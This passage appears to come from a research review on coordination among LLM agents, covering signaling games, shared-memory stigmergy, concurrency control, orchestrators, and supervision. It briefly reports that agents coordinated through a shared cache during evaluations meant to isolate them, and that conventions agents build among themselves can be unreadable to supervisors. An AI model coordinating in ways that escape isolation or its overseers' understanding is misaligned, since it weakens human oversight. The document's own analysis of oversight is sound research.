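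The researchers asked models to write programs that could each play both roles, Alice and Bob, and told them that their programs would play with independently written ones. They then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob.

| Model | Alice and Bob from one program | From separate runs of the same model | From different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
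| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with copies of themselves because separate runs of each model nearly always chose the same code. Claude Opus 4.5 did not, because its runs usually chose conflicting codes. Each figure for separate runs comes from only three pairs of programs, so the exact scores of the less consistent models are very uncertain. Every model averaged far less than the guaranteed 5 points when paired with other models.

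The transcripts of agents that chose each move during play, rather than writing a program, show how this happened. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was inherently better, but used the light anyway and treated "on" as "cat". As Bob, GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant "dog" and didn't consider declining to guess.

### Imagining yourself in the partner's place

People often predict how others will react by assuming that others are like themselves, which Klein and colleagues warn usually works badly with machines. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made much the same mistake with each other, since each used its own likely response as a guide to its partner's. The warning therefore also applies between machines built on different models.

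Simply telling agents that they were playing with a copy of themselves made them do worse, even though copies ought to be an exception. When GPT-5.2 played Alice without this information, it removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that an identical instance was playing Bob, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

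One possible reason is that copies in different positions have different prompts. An Alice who sees a cat may find it obvious that "on" means "cat", while an Alice who sees a dog may find it obvious that "on" means "dog". To predict Bob, she would have to work out what she would conclude if she hadn't seen the animal.

More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 when it had more room to reason, and Hayler and colleagues found that the extra reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a shared code. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the wall in 74% of trials at high effort and in none at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% of trials even at high effort.

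### When the labels help

Models did much better when their task contained a real focal point. In one game, the first player had to signal card 1 or card 2 by choosing action A or action C. Almost every program matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10. Other-play doesn't use the order of the letters, so it would choose the safe option, which scores 8.

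Agents that chose each move as they played also did well in a game of hints based on resemblance, where one player picks a card from its own hand to indicate a card in its partner's. Across pairings of four different models, they won every game in three of the four types of situation and 92% in the hardest, which required them to infer what a hint meant from the hints their partner had *not* given.

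Labels caused trouble when they suggested different pairings. In the cat and dog game, some programs misapplied alphabetical order and paired "cat" with "on", although "off" comes before "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and paired "cat" with "off". An agent that read the rules in German would also get the opposite alphabetical order for the animals, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

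In a variant of the lever game, one lever offered a slightly larger reward than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the larger reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would have been sensible if the partner had made it too. A focal point helps only if there is just one, or if the agents agree on which kind matters more.

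### What copies gain and lose

Similarity helps agents when they need to make the same choice but hurts them when they need to make different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of one model in games without communication and compared their scores with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Pairs usually beat this baseline, but open-weight models fell below it when the players had to choose differently or when each preferred a different way of matching. Larger teams were much less reliable than pairs.

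Hayler and colleagues mention a real case in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other go first. Yielding works well with a human driver who then goes ahead, but two cars that both yield are stuck.

Copies in identical situations need something to tell them apart, such as an assigned number or a random choice. In Anthropic's trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. If each agent had added a random four-digit number, the chance that at least two agents picked the same number would have been about 4%, because 30 agents make 435 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching.

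Copies can also make the same mistakes, which makes them weaker checks on one another. Suppose an agent and its checker each have a 10% chance of misreading a requirement. If their errors are independent, both will misread it 1% of the time. If they always make the same error, that rises to 10%. In general, where p is the chance of an error and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors, both are wrong with probability

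p² + ρp(1 − p).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure under independence. Two copies that agree may therefore have predicted each other perfectly and still both be wrong, like the GPT-4o agents that both insisted their grids matched.

### Using a partner's traces

Agents can also benefit from each other's work without predicting anything. Termites building a nest respond to what other termites have already built, a form of coordination called stigmergy. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would coordinate through traces of each other's work without knowing that any other agents were there.

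Each trial involved four copies of one model and a shared store where agents could save and look up values. The instructions described the store as a place for an agent to keep its own intermediate work and did not mention other agents. Two agents each had half of one problem. For instance, one had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had separate problems they could solve alone.

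Two researchers ran the experiment with independently written software. With a shared store, both GPT-6 Astra agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 trials in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. They never succeeded when each agent had a private store that looked exactly the same.

A sentence in the prompt telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting" made nearly as much difference. With it, at least one agent read a value saved by another in all 50 trials, compared with 1 of 50 without it. Both versions of the software gave the same result.

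Timing explains most of this. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and partners typically saved their first value one step later. With the sentence, 99 of the 100 agents with half a problem in one version, and 97 in the other, looked again after the partner had saved its value. Without it, none did. Nearly all the agents with half a problem also saved something when the sentence was there, compared with about a quarter when it wasn't.

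Other models mostly differed in whether they saved anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half in 100 trials, so its partner had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, the model succeeded every time.

These agents used a partner's trace, but there is little evidence that they had a model of the partner. GPT-6 Astra saved its half just as often when the store was private, which suggests that it was keeping notes for itself. Of 381 agents that had half a problem and read another agent's value, only 21 mentioned another party in their reasoning, and none of those were GPT-6 Astra agents. However, agents may have recognised another party without writing it down.

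The task also supplied a focal point by naming the two halves C_A and C_B, so agents tended to save and look for values under those names. When agents invented their own names, copies sometimes chose the same one for different things. In one trial, the two agents had separate problems but both saved their answers as "eighth_term", and the later answer, 77, replaced the earlier one, 52. The agent that had written 52 noticed the error and still submitted the right answer.

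Models can similarly draw on shared background without recognising that it is shared. In the picture-card game from *Beneath the Surface*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had read the same stories. Their reasoning showed awareness of this more than 90% of the time when the researchers told them so, and 10% or less when they had to infer it. Yet Gemini still based 83% of its clues on the stories without being told that its partner knew them.

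A trace can be enough when an agent needs only a value that will stay correct. But the reader can't tell from the trace whether its author plans to change the value or knows that someone else now depends on it. Because agents can coordinate through traces, a developer can't assume that they are working separately just because nobody told them about each other. In July 2026, agents coordinated through a shared cache during evaluations in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

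### Adaptable or predictable?

An agent that could adjust to any partner would need fewer conventions. But Klein and colleagues point out that the more a machine adapts to people, the harder it may be for them to predict what it will do. People may then become reluctant to adapt to the machine.

Two adaptable agents can have the same problem. Suppose one agent saves dates with the day first and the other with the month first. If each switches to whatever the other did last time, they will swap formats forever. If only one of them switches, they will match on the next attempt. More generally, if they switch independently with probabilities a and b, the chance that they match next time is

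a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

This is 1 if one agent always switches and the other never does, 0 if both always switch, and 1/2 if each tosses a coin. An agent that never switches can therefore be a good partner for one that does.

Hayler and colleagues found a related trade-off when they tried to make agents more predictable. They gave every agent the same written principle of avoiding actions that depend on an arbitrary code or an arbitrary choice of who does what. With this principle, programs from different models averaged 4.46 points in the cat and dog game, up from −0.51. Agents that chose each move as they played scored exactly 5 in every pairing of four models. The shared principle is a kind of advance agreement, but it is between developers, who don't need to foresee the particular task.

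The same principle lowered scores when the players had time to learn. In a ten-round version of the game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 without it, because they could set a precedent by settling on a code in the early rounds and then keeping to it. With the principle, they took the safe option in every round and scored 50. When two agents had to cross a weak bridge one at a time, the principle also led each to wait for the other to go first.

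Agents also change between versions, even if they don't adapt during a task. Gemini 3 Pro used the light as a code for the animal. In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 games as Alice, which means it removed the wall every time. The newer model was the safer partner for a stranger, but an agent that had learned the old code would have predicted its behavior wrongly.

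## Which designs keep each agent's picture of the others current?

Keeping track of partners takes effort, and a team can spend more on it than the extra members are worth. Klein and colleagues make the point with a relay race. Four runners suit a 400-metre track, but 24 would lose more time passing the baton than they gained from fresh legs. Drawing on earlier studies, they list four costs of coordination:

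- waiting, when one party can't start until another has finished;
- communicating, which covers the effort of managing each hand-off;
- redirecting, when parties go on working to an old plan because news of the change hasn't reached them;
- diagnosing, when something goes wrong and any of several parties could have caused it.

An agent can't reduce the work of coordinating just by sending fewer signals, because teams that signal too little are more likely to lose common ground and then need more messages to rebuild it. But signals also interrupt the agents who receive them. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which pilots missed critical checklist steps after air traffic controllers interrupted them to ask for information.

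### When should an agent speak up?

The 2004 article on the ten challenges gives an example of too few signals. When ice causes uneven lift on an aircraft's wings, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over late and unprepared. A coding agent does something similar if it keeps working around a partner's faulty function. Its own tests pass, so the partner never hears about the fault.

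Designers usually add an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but according to the article, these alarms tend to come too early or too late. Suppose the alarm sounds when the automation has used 80% of its available correction. If the correction is growing by one percentage point a minute, the crew has 20 minutes left and may not need to act yet. At 20 points a minute, the crew has one minute. A better alarm would compare the time remaining with the time the crew needs to prepare, which depends on what else they are doing.

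Milind Tambe's STEAM, a 1997 system for teams of software agents, has a general rule for deciding when to send a message. Tambe used it to run simulated helicopter pilots, among other teams. Under joint intention theory, a pilot who finds that a shared task is over must make sure that the whole team knows. STEAM also takes into account what the message costs and whether the others already know. Let τ be the probability that they don't, M the cost of the resulting miscoordination, and C the cost of the message. Staying silent has an expected cost of τM, so the agent should send the message if

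τM > C.

Pilots flying in clear weather didn't report each point they passed on their route, since their teammates could see it too and little depended on it. They did report enemy tanks, even though their teammates had probably seen those too, because wrongly assuming so would have done much more harm.

In the online shop, suppose each message takes the migrator and the scaler half a minute of work. The migrator has just copied another batch of addresses. There is a 90% chance that the scaler doesn't know, but its ignorance would waste only a tenth of a minute. The expected saving from a message is therefore 0.09 minutes, less than the message takes, so the migrator should not send one. Later, the migrator is about to delete the old column. It has already posted notices, so the chance that the scaler doesn't know is only 5%, but its ignorance would cause an outage that wastes an hour. The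 expected saving is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the migrator should send another message.

Sometimes the agent isn't sure that there is a problem. If δ is the probability that the problem is real and N is the cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes

δτM > C + (1 − δ)N.

Suppose the migrator suspects that a billing program makes the deletion impossible. The scaler probably hasn't heard (τ = 0.9), and a false alarm would make it abandon 20 minutes of preparation. The migrator should then call off the deletion if it is more than about 28% sure. If it is less sure, it can use STEAM's milder message, a warning of a possible threat, which does no harm if wrong but helps the team less.

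In tests, pilots using the rule completed their missions. Teams that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and their simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six pilots. Teams that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle because they didn't send one moderately important message.

The hard part is estimating τ. STEAM assumed that pilots in the same place saw the same things, which doesn't hold for coding agents working in separate copies of a codebase. It also assumed that messages get through. If a partner reads a message in time with probability r, the expected saving falls to rτM. Agents in ParallACT read about one in five messages before their first edit. At that rate, the migrator's warning about the deletion would save an expected 0.6 minutes and use 0.5, so the migrator should wait for a reply rather than assume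 the warning has been read.

### Locks, leases and version checks

Another approach is to build the shared files or database so that an agent can't easily act on outdated information. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are really problems of concurrency, which database designers have studied for decades. A model may think for minutes before taking an action that lasts milliseconds, and in that time its partners can change whatever it has read. The argument goes too far in places. For example, they attribute all the misalignment between agents in Cemri and colleagues' collection to stale or inconsistent information, although that category includes agents that ignored what a partner told them. But the database techniques do prevent some errors.

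The simplest design is a lock. An agent takes the lock on a file before starting work and releases it when it finishes, while other agents wait. Nobody can then wrongly assume that the file is free, but the others have to assume that whoever holds the lock is still working. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. The agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or failed while holding it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three.

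A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, so an agent that has crashed can't block the others for ever. But an agent may think for longer than its lease lasts, then write to the file believing the lease is still valid. To prevent this, the coordination system in *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) gives each new lease a higher number, called a fencing token, and rejects work that carries an old one.

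Locking only the items that agents change would not have protected the canary on the Kubernetes cluster, because the two agents changed different things. They would also have had to lock what they read. B would then have waited to add its canary to the list of services that A had read, while A waited to change the image that B had read, leaving them in a deadlock. The system would have had to cancel one agent's work, which is difficult if some of it has already taken effect on a live cluster.

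Version checks let agents work without waiting for one another. An agent notes an item's version number when it reads the item, and writes its result only if the number hasn't changed. Otherwise it reads the item again and reconsiders. This prevents it from unknowingly overwriting a partner's change. Cursor found version checks simpler and more robust than locks. However, a check on the item being written doesn't detect changes to anything else the agent has read. B's canary was a new object with no earlier version, so the check would have passed.

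A stricter method, optimistic concurrency control, checks everything the agent has read and makes it start again if any of it has changed. Starting again wastes little time when a database operation takes milliseconds. But if an agent works for ten minutes on something a partner changes six times an hour, the earlier staleness calculation gives it a 63% chance of having to start again, and it would need 2.7 attempts on average.

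Many of those changes don't matter to the agent's plan, and a language model can often tell which ones do. Lyu and colleagues built their system, CoAgent, around this ability:

1. The system decides at the start in what order the agents' work should appear to have happened.
2. The agents all work at once, and the system records how to undo each change they make.
3. When one agent changes something that a later one in the order has read, the system notifies the later agent.
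4. That agent judges whether the change affects its plan and, if so, redoes only the steps that depended on it.
5. The system itself undoes and reapplies any changes made in the wrong order.

If A came before B in the order, B would learn that the image had changed and could rebuild its canary.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten workloads in which the agents' work collided. Uncoordinated agents succeeded in only 13% of trials. Agents using locks averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one at a time. Optimistic concurrency control ran at 0.93 times the speed of working one at a time and used 83% more tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 15% more tokens, and stayed within 5% of the success rate of agents working one at a time. It relies on the agents to judge the notifications correctly, and agents running an inexpensive model,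 DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged whether a notification mattered in 5% of trials.

### Designs that merge cleanly but don't fit

Some data structures let several parties make edits without waiting for each other or having their edits rejected. In a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, each party edits its own copy, and the copies end up identical whatever order the edits arrive in. Shared online documents often work this way.

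In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) let up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents write code together in such a structure. One agent wrote an outline with placeholders. Each of the others picked a free placeholder, wrote its name there, waited 50 milliseconds, and began work if its name was still there. The wait was meant to ensure that only one agent filled each placeholder. But Pugachev reports that edits took a median of 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents, and one in twenty took over 200 milliseconds, so two agents could each have started before seeing the other's claim.

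The experiment comprised 600 runs on six small web applications, half of them with agents working in parallel. No merge failed, but when Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand, about 5–10% had what he calls semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. That figure is preliminary and hard to reconcile with the rates the paper gives elsewhere, 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Parallel work was 21% faster on the best task and 39% slower on the worst, partly because the parallel agents wrote much more code.

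A CRDT guarantees that all the agents have the same text, but it can't ensure that the parts of the text work together. If one agent's function returns a price in dollars and another agent's code expects cents, the merged file contains both pieces as written and gives the wrong total. A clean merge can be worse than a conflict, which would at least have drawn someone's attention to that code.

| Mechanism | False assumption it prevents | False assumption it leaves possible |
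|---|---|---|
| Lock | Nobody else is changing this item | The agent holding the lock is still working |
| Numbered lease | An agent whose lease has expired can still write | Items outside the lease haven't changed |
| Version check on the item written | The item is as the agent last saw it | Other things the agent read haven't changed |
| Check on everything read | What the agent read is still true | The result will stay right afterwards |
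| Notification and repair | The agent's plan still fits the current state | A change that the agent dismissed really was irrelevant |
| Automatic merging | The agents' copies differ only briefly | The agents' designs are compatible |

### Declaring changes in advance

If an agent announces its changes before writing any code, others can spot a clash while it is still easy to avoid. In Claim Plane, each agent declares which version of the code it is starting from, what it will change, what it may also have to change, and which parts of the code it relies on. A program that uses no language model compares these declarations and can let two agents work at once, make one wait, or reject a declaration. If one agent later changes something that another relied on, the program marks the second agent's work as stale until that agent has revised its declaration and had it approved again.

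Nikolaev set out the design in a July 2026 paper and tested it in a second *Claim Plane* paper in August 2026, using 30 pairs of features from CooperBench. The benchmark labels 15 of the pairs as conflicting and 15 as clean. One model wrote all the declarations in advance, and a cheaper one then wrote the code for every pair three times under each of four arrangements. The strict version of Claim Plane treated every possible change as definite, while the flexible version let agents start with only their definite changes and request the others when needed.

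| Arrangement | Both features worked: all pairs | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs | Runs in which one agent waited for the other | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no declarations | 23% | 7% | 40% | 0% | 134 s |
| Claim Plane, strict | 50% | 60% | 40% | 97% | 188 s |
| Claim Plane, flexible | 22% | 33% | 11% | 40% | 172 s |
| Always one after the other | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 181 s |

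The strict version more than doubled the success rate by making almost all the agents take turns, including in 42 of the 45 clean runs. But it was no more reliable than always taking turns, slightly slower by Nikolaev's estimate, and nearly four times as expensive once planning is included.

The flexible version kept most of the clean pairs working in parallel, but it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to make a change that nobody had declared. In 45 of those cases, the declaration named the right file, but the planner hadn't predicted the right lines. Better messages can't remove this limit on mutual predictability, because an agent can't tell its partner what it doesn't yet know about its own work. A more practical system would let an agent extend its declaration partway through. The 30 pairs come from only seven tasks, so all these percentages are uncertain, but the pattern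 was much the same in each of the three repetitions.

### Scheduling the work

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a scheduler that uses declarations to set the order of work before any agent starts, and a benchmark for it, NP-Bench. The scheduler groups tasks into batches so that no two in a batch change the same file. It also has an agent that changes an interface merge its work before any agent that uses the interface. Muku compared three conditions: no coordination, a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a certain file, and the scheduler.

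Across nine scripted scenarios, the merged code was sound in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the scheduler. The warnings helped when tasks followed one another but came too late when agents worked at the same time.

Real agents then tried a task in which one agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to whole cents and the other had to add up invoices. The two changes always merged without conflicts, but with no coordination or only a vague warning, Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 times. With the scheduler, it succeeded all 15 times. GPT-5-Codex also succeeded with the scheduler in all five of its attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five.

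But the scheduler also gave the second agent the exact new format, which the warning left out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that comparisons between designs for agent teams often fail to separate the effect of better coordination from that of extra information. NP-Bench is a clear example, and Muku acknowledges that a detailed but late warning would have made a fairer comparison. The short update in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* suggests that the information alone might account for much of the gain.

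Muku also wrote the declarations by hand, so the results don't show how well the scheduler would work with an agent's own guesses, which were the weak point in Claim Plane. NP-Bench also doesn't measure how much time the schedule adds. If 32 tasks all change one file and none can move elsewhere, the scheduler has to create 32 batches, and the agents work one at a time.

### Commitments that a partner can check

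An agent can declare what it intends to do, but about a third of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined in CooperBench involved broken commitments. Commitments are therefore more useful when an agent's partner can check them itself.

An agent can provide this by pasting a function's exact signature into its message. The signature is the line of code that gives the function's name, inputs and default values. In the Jinja case, one agent described the case-sensitive option as on by default while the other meant it to be off. If both had pasted their signatures and compared them, the mismatch would have been obvious. An agent can also save the signature to the shared code as a stub, a function with no content yet, so that its partner can immediately write code that calls it.

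Agents can agree on a function's signature and still differ on what it returns, because a function that returns whole dollars can have the same signature as one that returns whole cents. An integration test, which runs the combined code, would catch that difference if it added up an invoice with a known total. Agents can write such a test together before they start, as a precise record of what they agreed.

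The agents in Carlini's compiler project could communicate only through shared files, and he relied heavily on tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic tests that each change had to pass. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem. Even with the tests, new features and fixes often broke something as the compiler neared the limit of what the model could do.

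An agent's test result can also go stale if a partner changes the code before the merge. Claim Plane therefore takes a fixed snapshot of each agent's work, tests the snapshot, and merges exactly that version.

### Putting one agent in charge

If 20 agents each need a model of every other agent, they need 380 partner models in total. If all 20 report to an orchestrator that assigns and tracks the work, 40 are enough, because each worker and the orchestrator only need models of each other. In ParallACT, a coordinating agent that knew both requirements brought pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents close to the solo result.

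*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system called CAID. A manager first gets the code running and adds any stubs the workers will need, so that they all start from the same version. Each worker then makes and tests its changes in a separate copy, and the manager merges the results. If a merge fails, the worker whose change caused the conflict must fetch the latest version and resolve it. That worker already knows what its change was for, whereas a separate reviewer would have to work this out from the code.

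Yang and colleagues report that CAID scored 63.3% and a single agent scored 57.2%. Without separate copies, the team scored 55.5%, so having a manager was not enough by itself to beat one agent.

Cursor also moved to a hierarchy. After its agents switched from locks to version checks, they stopped blocking each other but made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the hard problems. Cursor then divided them into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which completed one task at a time without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could then save changes to the same branch with few conflicts, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

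An orchestrator has drawbacks too. Every worker inherits its mistakes, and everything that passes through it may have to wait. Cursor tried having one agent check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped the role because it caused more delays than it prevented. The orchestrator's own picture can also go out of date. Lin notes that planners should wake up when their tasks are finished, but did not yet do so. Agents that work for different companies may be unable to use an orchestrator, since someone would have to see everyone's private goals.

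Lin's account is first-hand, but Cursor sells coding agents and hasn't published a controlled comparison. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attempted one, giving five arrangements of agents the same model, tools and prompt template for 100 forecasting questions. No two arrangements differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With so few questions, they could easily have missed a real difference. Forecasting agents also don't overwrite each other's work, so an orchestrator may matter more when agents share a codebase.

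### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger team. In September 2026, agents running on an unreleased model proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

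OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. Separate groups tried to prove and to disprove that smooth flow always continues. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and put that solution in their prompts. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others in new prompts. The group that succeeded had received such a prompt. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how agents within a group chose what to send or to whom.

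The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages during the 88 hours they worked on the problem, or about three per agent per hour. A group of that size has nearly 50 million possible pairs, so if each message had gone to a single recipient, about 95% of the pairs would never have been in direct contact. Most agents therefore can't have had detailed models of most others.

Mathematics suits such a loose arrangement because an agent can rely on a partner's proved theorem without worrying that someone will change it an hour later, as they might change a shared function. A proof is also easy to check without trusting its author, and the check can be stricter than the tests most software projects have. Once the agents had their argument, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

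### Can the supervisors follow?

Agents can share enough common ground to work together even when the people responsible for them don't share it. But some agent teams provide the observability that Christoffersen and Woods called for. Anyone can read the edit history of Carlini's compiler and see the agents claim one task after another. Claim Plane's short, structured declarations record what an agent intends to do as well as what it has done.

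A large team of agents can produce a record too long for a person to read. Spending ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages would take 7,500 hours. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens of output, which would take one person over 700 years to read without a break. OpenAI says it monitored the agents throughout, but when its staff wanted to pass ideas between the groups, they had an AI system pick out the useful ones. People who rely on such summaries have common ground with the summariser, and only indirectly with the agents.

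A supervisor who can read every word of the agents' log might still not understand it. Someone who opened the log at round eight of the light-bulb game, after copies of Grok 4.1 Fast had settled on a code, would see that the light was on but wouldn't know that this meant "cat". Agents that work together for weeks may build up many such conventions. Supervisors could ask them to keep a glossary, or periodically bring in a new agent that has to be briefed in plain language, which would also show whether the record makes sense to an outsider.

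An agent can also misjudge what others have noticed. The ten-challenges article describes an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called one of his staff to make sure the staff member had seen it, because he couldn't tell from the display who had noticed. Similarly, an agent that posts its plans to a shared log can't tell from the posting whether its supervisor has read them. If nobody objects to a planned deletion, it may be because nobody has opened the log. The agent should wait for explicit approval before taking a step that nobody can undo.
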